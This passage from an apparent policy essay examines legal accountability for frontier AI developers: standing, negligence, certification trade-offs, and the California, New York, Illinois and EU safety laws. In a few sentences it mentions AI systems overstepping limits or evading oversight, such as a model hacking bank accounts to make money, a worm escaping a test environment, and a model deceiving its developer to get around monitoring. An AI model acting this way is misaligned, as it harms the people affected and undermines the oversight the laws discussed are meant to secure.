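5. A developer that breaches its duty must publish an explanation, correct the failure and pay a penalty, even if nobody suffered any harm. Anyone whom the breach injured may also sue for compensation. Passing official tests is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

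Paragraph 1 specifies who is owed the duty because a statute that merely ordered developers to run tests might leave only the state with grounds for complaint. Civil recourse theory ties lawsuits to injuries, so paragraphs 2 and 3 let people act before an attack. Paragraph 3 also makes the Inspector answerable, unlike the planner's Testing Board, which could keep a useless test for three years without replying to anyone.

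The developer bears the burden of proof because it has the evidence. When evidence is missing or evenly balanced, whoever bears the burden loses. If the hospital bore it, the developer could improve its chances in court by keeping poor records.

### Who should be able to complain?

A useful complaint has to come from someone who knows that something is wrong and wants to act on it. None of the obvious candidates reliably meets both conditions.

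| Who might have standing | What they know | How they might abuse it or fail to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Test results from every developer | Going easy on companies that its staff may later work for |
| Attorney general | The law, and complaints from many residents | Choosing cases that win votes |
| Injured person | The damage, but often not its cause | Suing the richest company instead of the most careless one |
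| Employee | What colleagues knew, and when | Pursuing a personal grievance, or leaking secrets to a rival |
| Independent auditor | The company's files, and how other companies compare | Overlooking problems to keep a client |
| Other governments | Attacks on their own territory | Hampering a foreign competitor |

Employees often learn of a problem first, but they depend on the company for their jobs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) collects fifty older arrangements that let someone check or object to a decision. On Toyota's production lines, for example, any worker can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Engineers at an AI developer would need similar protection before many of them asked their employer hard questions. Auditors have a different problem, which is that the company they audit pays them. Enron paid the accounting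 firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen approved its books, and both firms collapsed.

Since the candidates have different weaknesses, it makes sense to give standing to several of them. If three people each independently had an even chance of objecting to a breach, the chance that nobody objected would be one in eight. The benefit shrinks if they all rely on the same information. An Inspector and an attorney general who learn of problems only from the developer's reports will miss the same things.

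More complainants will also bring more mistaken and malicious complaints. The draft therefore gives many people the right to ask questions but only the Inspector and the courts the power to halt a release, since an unjustified halt could set a developer back by weeks of its lead, whereas an unjustified question only takes up some staff time. Foreign governments get no special power in the draft, because a government that wanted to help its own companies could send a stream of questions about trade secrets. Two governments could still grant each other a right to question developers by treaty, and they would need something like it to detect breaches of an agreement to slow down.

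### A power to stop, by contract

An outsider could also acquire the power to stop a developer by contract, without waiting for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Such evaluators can look, warn and publish, but as far as Rosenbacke and colleagues can tell, no laboratory has said who outside the company can stop anything. They would turn the evaluators into supervisors by adding:

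- money from a fund to which all participating laboratories contribute, so that no laboratory pays the people who inspect it;
- a written path for concerns, which go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step;
- authority to halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

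The person who holds this authority would not report to the chief executive. The contract would need to specify what evidence a stop requires, how long the stop lasts and how the laboratory can appeal. Supervisors would have to record their decisions not to act, because unused powers are a familiar problem in banking. The Swiss regulator FINMA expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest one when the bank collapsed in 2023.

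Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that supervision by contract has a precedent in banking, where it came before supervision by statute. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that investigated members when rumours arose about them. It published its findings and suspended or expelled banks that did not pass.

Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a laboratory facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work outside the contract's reach. Investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but the researchers concede that this would bind only willing laboratories. They present the contract as a way to build expertise while legislators write a statute.

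The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. This would suit developers in an assurance game. But it looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which carries the antitrust risk that Felstead described.

The contract would do less for the hospital because it would be between the supervisor and the laboratory. If the supervisor allowed a dangerous release, the hospital generally could not insist on stopping it. The evidence is also thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues call their fifty examples illustrative, and three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

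### Why the company should bear the duty

The draft takes its $1 billion threshold from an illustrative figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that frontier AI laws should apply to companies based on what they spend or do, rather than on whether a particular model crosses a technical threshold.

One reason is that technical thresholds go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

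Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. It may also have two models that are dangerous when used together, because one is a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and the other is less capable but has that knowledge.

The planner's Testing Board would also have to decide whether each small update to a model made it a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems, and report major decisions in between. They compare frontier AI to banking, where a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines are easier to regulate product by product because they rarely become more dangerous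 through anything their makers do after shipping them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and they do not argue from standing. But the accountability view gives another reason to agree with them, because a demand has to go to someone who can answer it. If the duty depended on the model, a developer could tell the hospital that the model was too small to count, or that the fault lay in its own security procedures rather than in the model. A developer with a duty of care over all its work would have to explain what it did.

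The obvious way to evade such a law would be to split a company into subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts already look past similar arrangements in corporate and labour law, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to spot. Small companies are a harder problem, because a spending threshold will miss them if dangerous abilities spread to models that are cheap to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. If a small company harmed a hospital, the hospital would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

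### How negligence would apply to a developer

American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, argue that it can help to govern frontier AI until there is proper regulation, and can support that regulation afterwards. To win compensation for negligence, a hospital would broadly have to show that:

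1. the developer's activities foreseeably put it at risk, so the developer owed it a duty of care;
2. the developer did not take reasonable care;
3. this failure caused the damage, without some unforeseeable event intervening;
4. the damage is of a kind that the law compensates, such as physical injury or harm to property.

Courts consider expert opinion and usual industry practice when deciding what care was reasonable. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A breach of the testing rule could therefore help the hospital prove negligence even if the rule does not mention lawsuits.

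Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable in each of these cases:

- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world.
- A user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A company releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

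The last case is difficult because someone else chose to commit the crime. Courts tend to excuse defendants who could not have foreseen the misuse. Many AI companies have publicly acknowledged that criminals might misuse their models, which makes this defense harder to use. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. State courts could disagree about AI in the same way. When the article appeared in 2024, there was little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

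A few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, make people liable for the damage they cause, however careful they were. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify for this strict liability, but courts are reluctant to add to the list. Developers might also face the rules for defective products if courts decide that AI systems are products. In 2024, courts most often held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object.

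Even if a regulator enforces the testing rule, there are reasons to allow lawsuits as well. After harm occurs, a court judges what a particular developer did, so nobody has to predict every danger in advance. Companies may find it harder to influence courts across fifty states than a single agency. Damages also add to the penalty for breaking safety rules, which matters most when the regulator is unlikely to notice the breach. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer could still be liable if it passed all twelve tests on an official list but its engineers knew of another danger.

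However, fear of negligence claims can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because documenting one creates evidence for a future plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat this as evidence of care. The draft's presumption against developers with missing records has the same purpose.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) favors relying much more on tort law and other general law. He argues that lawmakers cannot know enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, that large companies tend to capture the rules, and that the rules soon become outdated. These are fair worries about the planner's list of tests. But without a special statute, people could demand little of a developer that skipped its tests and happened to cause no harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say they would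 probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one.

### Trading liability for a certificate

Ramakrishnan's collaborator on company-based regulation has a much lower opinion of lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a trade:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that set safety and security standards.
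2. A developer may choose to have one of these bodies certify it and audit it every year.
3. In return, the developer becomes immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. The immunity does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the private body can withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards.
5. If a private body has itself been negligent, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer that it certified loses its immunity.

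The proposal draws on Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but a developer can stay out and accept ordinary liability. A developer that joins is still liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escapes from the company's systems and defrauds people. Developers have a reason to avoid lax certifiers because all the developers a lax certifier approved could lose their immunity together. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission might hesitate to use it against companies that had done nothing wrong.

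Ball's main argument is that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and AI has even more possible misuses. Ball imagines a world of apes in which one ape finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and starts selling the water. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone ever does with human intelligence.

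Negligence law requires both that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant was careless. A phone company can do little about any particular fraud committed over its network, whereas a developer can test its model for cyberattack ability and add safeguards. A careful developer already has a defence if no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the misuse.

Ball's practical arguments are stronger. Judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first standards of care, in whatever cases reached them, and one bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue whoever had the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up that used models made by Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, however little it was to blame. Lawsuits are also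 an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with about 85% under the US programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries.

To see what the trade costs the injured, suppose that criminals use a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital. The hospital loses $40 million, and the developer was careless, but not grossly so. Because the developer is certified, the hospital gets nothing from it, and the criminals are unlikely to pay. Without the certificate, the hospital might have had a 30% chance of recovering its loss, worth $12 million on average. For hospitals to be no worse off on average, certification would have to make such attacks 30% less likely. If legal costs would take half of any award, a 15% reduction would be enough.

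A good certifier might achieve that, but the calculation leaves out what matters most on the accountability view. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over documents and explain itself to the people it injured. Under the trade, the developer answers instead to a private body of its own choosing. The developer also decides whether to opt in, even though the hospital loses a claim. On Darwall and Darwall's view, only the hospital should be able to waive that claim.

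Ball describes softer versions. The immunity could end above $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths, or certification could instead create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Ball thinks some developers might then decline to take part. The presumption seems much better for injured people, because they keep the right to a hearing. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry more generally that protecting developers that meet a set standard gives them less reason to exceed it, and could freeze safety practices while the science is still young.

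### Does the power to punish change behaviour?

The case for standing assumes that people behave better when others can act against them. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 112 students, who played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. If all four gave everything, each earned 32. If one kept everything while the others gave everything, that student earned 44 and the others earned 24 each.

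The students played ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they could not, and the order varied between students. In the punishment rounds, they saw how much each group member had given and could then assign penalty points, each of which took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while the other students were put in a new random group each round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone.

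| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students' contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students gave all their tokens in the last punishment round. If all the students had been selfish and known that the others were too, none would have paid to punish or given anything.

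In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, but groups whose members kept changing took nine rounds. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by roughly 20% in the stable groups and 10% in the changing ones. A few students also punished people who had given more than the average, and questionnaire answers suggested revenge and a wish to earn more than others as possible reasons.

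These results are encouraging for the accountability view, because McAdams and Nadler found that merely stating the law had no detectable effect in prisoner's dilemmas. But the students learned immediately and without effort exactly what everyone had contributed. A hospital sees only the damage and may never find out which model the attackers used, so it needs information as well as a right to complain.

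The students did not have to explain why they punished someone, and the person punished could not reply, so this was not yet accountability in Darwall's sense. But the punishment does not seem to have been simple calculation either. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people how angry they would be with someone who gave 2 tokens. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 6 when the rest of the group had given 14 to 18 tokens, and 4 when they had given 3 to 7. This fits Van Schoelandt's idea that resentment depends on a shared standard.

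Evidence about real lawsuits comes from military medicine. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue over care at a civilian hospital. Their families and military retirees can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how the possibility of a lawsuit affects care. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, using families and retirees to account for ordinary differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

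Frakes and Gruber found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the study's records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and that patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. The right to sue seems to have changed what doctors did without making patients measurably healthier.

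Active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so the effect may differ elsewhere. Military doctors presumably answered to their superiors. If so, the study compares one kind of accountability with another and does not show that doctors would do as well without any accountability.

Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less. The MD+DI trade press article *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?* describes another study by the same two economists, in which doctors with immunity performed about 4% more caesarean sections. Gruber explains that doctors who worry that treatment will harm patients may treat them less. A developer might similarly run tests that would impress a jury but be of little use to its engineers, or hold back a model that hospitals could have used to find their own weaknesses. The Inspector could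 discourage useless tests by publishing advice on which ones are informative, though this would move the draft closer to the planner's.

### Harms that lawsuits handle badly

A developer cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to lose at most $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that would remove the danger. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as they did for nuclear power companies under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and insurers could then charge careless developers more. But insurers usually cap payouts and might refuse to cover a risk that nobody knows how to estimate, so for the largest disasters, the power to halt a release is worth more than a right to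 compensation.

Small losses may also never reach court. If AI-assisted fraud costs a million people $30 each, none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer, and many will never learn that AI was involved. Other harms, such as interference in an election, may not involve the injury or property damage that tort law deals with. An attorney general can act for everybody and, under paragraph 5, does not have to find an injured person first, but the public then depends on one official's willingness to bring the case.

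Once an attack has succeeded, the safeguard that failed looks obviously inadequate, and a jury may blame the developer for a decision that was sensible at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left its critics alone. Judging by results can push people towards whatever is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. Paragraph 4 follows this advice by limiting the test to what the developer knew or should have known. A company could still write up its reasons after the event, so the draft should probably require it to file those reasons with the Inspector before each release.

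The most serious limit is timing. A lawsuit can take years, and most end in a settlement, which leaves no precedent to guide other developers. The right to ask questions can be used earlier, but a hospital has to know what to ask. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 and did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If people inside the company needed two months, an outsider is unlikely to raise the alarm in time. Of the people who can ask questions under paragraph 2, employees have the best chance of preventing an attack.

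Liability also deters developers only to the extent that they believe their models are dangerous. A company that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million will hardly worry about damages, even if the true chance is one in a hundred. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies keenest to release models may therefore be those that most underestimate the danger. They conclude that every developer of sufficiently powerful models should have to take certain precautions, whatever it thinks of the risk. A lawmaker who accepts this has to specify the precautions, and so needs at least a short version of the planner's list.

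## Which function do the enacted AI safety laws serve?

The three American states that regulate frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois, require each large developer to write its own safety plan, publish it and keep to it. None of them has written a list of tests like the planner's. California acted first. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

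*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't avoid these duties by splitting into subsidiaries.

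SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
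- evade the control of its developer or user.

The attack that cost the hospital $40 million, in which criminals used a model, would probably fall outside this definition. The loss is too small for the attack to qualify unless more than 50 people also died or were badly hurt, and the criminals may have been supervising the model.

### The developer writes the plan

SB 53 calls the plan a frontier AI framework and lists ten subjects for it. The developer must describe, among other things, how it:

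- decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if so;
- reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The statute sets no minimum under any of these headings. Two developers could both comply while running different cyberattack tests at different stages, so a hospital couldn't compare their results. This is management-based regulation, like the state laws that made factories write their own pollution plans. It requires every large developer to publish a plan on the same subjects but leaves the contents to the company.

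The legislature's findings suggest that even this only modestly changed what developers did. The legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, although some did not report consistently or fully enough. As in the opening example of developers that already run the same tests, the main change was that someone could now complain if a developer stopped.

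Rivals can't rely heavily on one another's frameworks either, because a developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company drops a test on 1 March, its competitors may not find out until the end of the month, which is a long delay in this industry.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they left out and why, and keep the full version for five years. Rivals and hospitals may get no advance notice from the report, since a developer can publish it on the day of release.

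The definition of release has a gap much like the one in the earlier example of 10,000 "research partners". Giving a model to outsiders does not count as release if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A court might rule that giving it to 10,000 evaluators who look like customers is a release, but the boundary is unclear.

The transparency report must also include "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer". A hospital can use it to ask about cyberattack tests, but SB 53 does not require the developer to answer.

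### Keeping to the plan

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can take the company to court and seek penalties if it doesn't. This clause does the most for accountability. Before 2026, a company could publish a careful safety policy, ignore it, and tell critics that the policy was its own business.

Celano's objection to plans made by someone else largely does not apply to California's statute, which holds each company to a plan the company makes itself. The drawback is that the company also decides how much to commit to.

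A breach is easier to prove when the commitment is precise. If a framework promises twelve named tests at least 14 days before each release, the attorney general can prove a breach by checking which tests were run and when, whereas a promise of "appropriate testing" may leave nothing to prove. Developers worried about penalties therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, which are less useful to everyone else. But the statute also penalises failure to publish a compliant framework, and the attorney general could argue that a sufficiently vague document does not comply because it does not describe the developer's approach at all.

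Another clause bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause serves both functions. Rivals and customers can plan around a developer's statements only if those statements are mostly true, and the attorney general can sue over false ones.

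### Who hears about an incident?

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most near misses don't count. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model qualifies only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The planner's draft covered near misses.

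Even when a developer reports, its competitors may learn little. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary without company names. It does not have to send technical lessons to other developers, so they might wait most of a year for a summary too general to use.

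Members of the public can also report incidents. But the Office "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public, so a hospital that suspects an AI model attacked it has no right to a review or a reply.

SB 53 also lacks the planner's promise not to use reports as evidence for penalties. Suppose an honest report would reveal that the developer broke its framework, each violation carries the maximum penalty of $1 million, and the attorney general pursues every known violation. Reporting then costs $1 million. Concealing the incident costs $2 million if anyone finds out, because failing to report is a second violation. A company that cares only about penalties will conceal the incident if the chance of discovery is below one-half.

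Large developers must also send the Office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The summaries give officials information they could not easily get otherwise, but rivals and the public never see them.

### What employees may demand

SB 53 gives employees the strongest standing to demand answers from a large developer. The developer must provide a way for certain employees to report serious dangers or violations anonymously. It must then update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response, and normally share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter.

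A developer may not retaliate against these employees, and they can sue if it does. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

These protections are narrow. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's networks and notices an AI agent sending strange traffic may not qualify. Covered employees are protected when they go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list leaves out journalists, the hospital that may be in danger and, oddly, the Office of Emergency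 Services.

Other employees can rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. But since SB 53 sets few minimum standards, a developer can do something dangerous without breaking the law. An employee outside the safety team who reports such a danger may therefore have little protection, even if she is the only person who has noticed it.

### Who may punish?

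Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety duties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in more than that in a day, about $1.4 million. In the two-developer game, such a fine would rarely turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a company could lose customers and staff because of a lawsuit, but a company that valued a lead over its rivals at hundreds of millions of dollars would still have reason to race.

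The penalty clause also covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the chapter sets no penalty if it doesn't. It would be hard to call these legal duties on the theory in Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State*, though they are still duties on Hart's view.

The hospital cannot sue for the penalty. But SB 53 states that it does not limit rights or remedies under other laws, so the hospital could still bring a negligence claim if it was harmed. The hospital could cite the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions the company thought necessary.

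### What California left out

The statute's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, to be able to shut their models down, and to undergo outside audits. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

SB 53 itself also lost provisions before it became law. An earlier version, summarised by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, required annual audits by independent third parties. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied.

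Only a mention of the duty of care remains, in the legislature's finding that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". Findings are not binding. If the legislature had put the phrase in the list of duties, the attorney general could have challenged a developer for following an inadequate plan as well as for departing from a good one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this omission. The advocacy group preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that those duties would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

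### New York and Illinois

New York revised those duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A planner would agree with her, while an accountability theorist would agree with the advocacy group.

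The amendments did not resolve the disagreement by adding specific tests. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It adds detail about what developers must publish, but little about what they must do to make a model safe. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026).

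New York has added an institution that California lacks, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules. The original bill let the attorney general see developers' unredacted safety plans. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that safety reports now go to the new office instead. The attorney general can still enforce some of the duties, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. If the office used its rulemaking power to standardise what developers report, it would come somewhat closer to the planner's Testing Board.

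Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It borrows many of its main duties from the other two states' laws but adds an annual independent third-party audit for large developers, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a broader shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves. The law also covers auditors' access, record retention and the publication of results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

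The auditors should make companies' self-written frameworks more credible to rivals. The attorney general may also learn about breaches that no company would admit. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its framework can report no problems at a company that faithfully follows a poor one.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all of them. The legislatures have coordinated quite well in that a company can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere.

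| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, usually following a code of practice |
| Who must be told? | The public; the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering an incident | The public; the new state office, within 72 hours | The public; the emergency management agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
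| Who may demand answers? | The attorney general, in court; safety employees, through an internal channel | The new state office and the attorney general | Independent auditors, from 2028 | The AI Office |
| Who may punish? | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The new state office and the attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The state, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | The European Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
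| May private persons sue? | Only safety employees, over retaliation | Not over breaches of the safety duties | Probably not over breaches of the safety duties | The Act creates no such right |
| When do the duties start? | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for state disclosure and whistleblower duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

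The New York entry on private lawsuits follows Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which describes the law before its final amendment. The Illinois entry is an inference from the laws the state used as models. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the Illinois reporting deadline.

### Europe's code and the AI Office

The European Union's AI Act imposes more definite duties. Article 55 applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must:

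1. evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and deliberately try to make them misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

A code of practice published in July 2025 provides much of the detail. Its safety chapter commits signatories to write a framework and to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting the model on the market. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days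 for serious harm to someone's health.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. The code is close to the non-binding announcement that Green thought could be enough for coordination. It gives companies a common procedure, and they have a further reason to choose it because they would have to justify an alternative. Signatories still choose many of their own tests and set their own limits, so the coordination is far from complete.

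The AI Office has much more power than California's Office of Emergency Services. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is large enough to matter in the two-developer game.

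Outsiders have a smaller role. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office, so the maker of a hospital's scheduling software could complain about the model inside it. The hospital can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. European law thus gives strong standing to one official body, and leaves injured people to ask that body to act or to sue under other laws.

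### What officials can still decide

The balance between the two functions depends in large part on how officials carry out the American statutes. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify another aim of SB 53. The statute is meant to produce evidence that will help lawmakers write better laws later, because acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. On this reading, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies can check what they say.

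This is almost exactly what Shapiro means by an economy of trust. California trusts developers' competence enough to let them write the plan, but requires them to publish it because it doesn't fully trust them. A planner could accept this arrangement until officials know which tests work and can replace it with common rules. An accountability theorist would want to know who can object in the meantime.

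Singer and colleagues mention three early choices for California: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort through incident reports. Detailed frameworks would help whether the law's function is coordination or accountability. If frameworks named their tests and passing scores, developers could compare their plans, and the attorney general could prove breaches more easily. But SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services dictate a framework's contents, so pressure for detail would have to come mainly from the attorney general's interpretation of the statute. New York's new office may be able to make a rule about how detailed frameworks must be.

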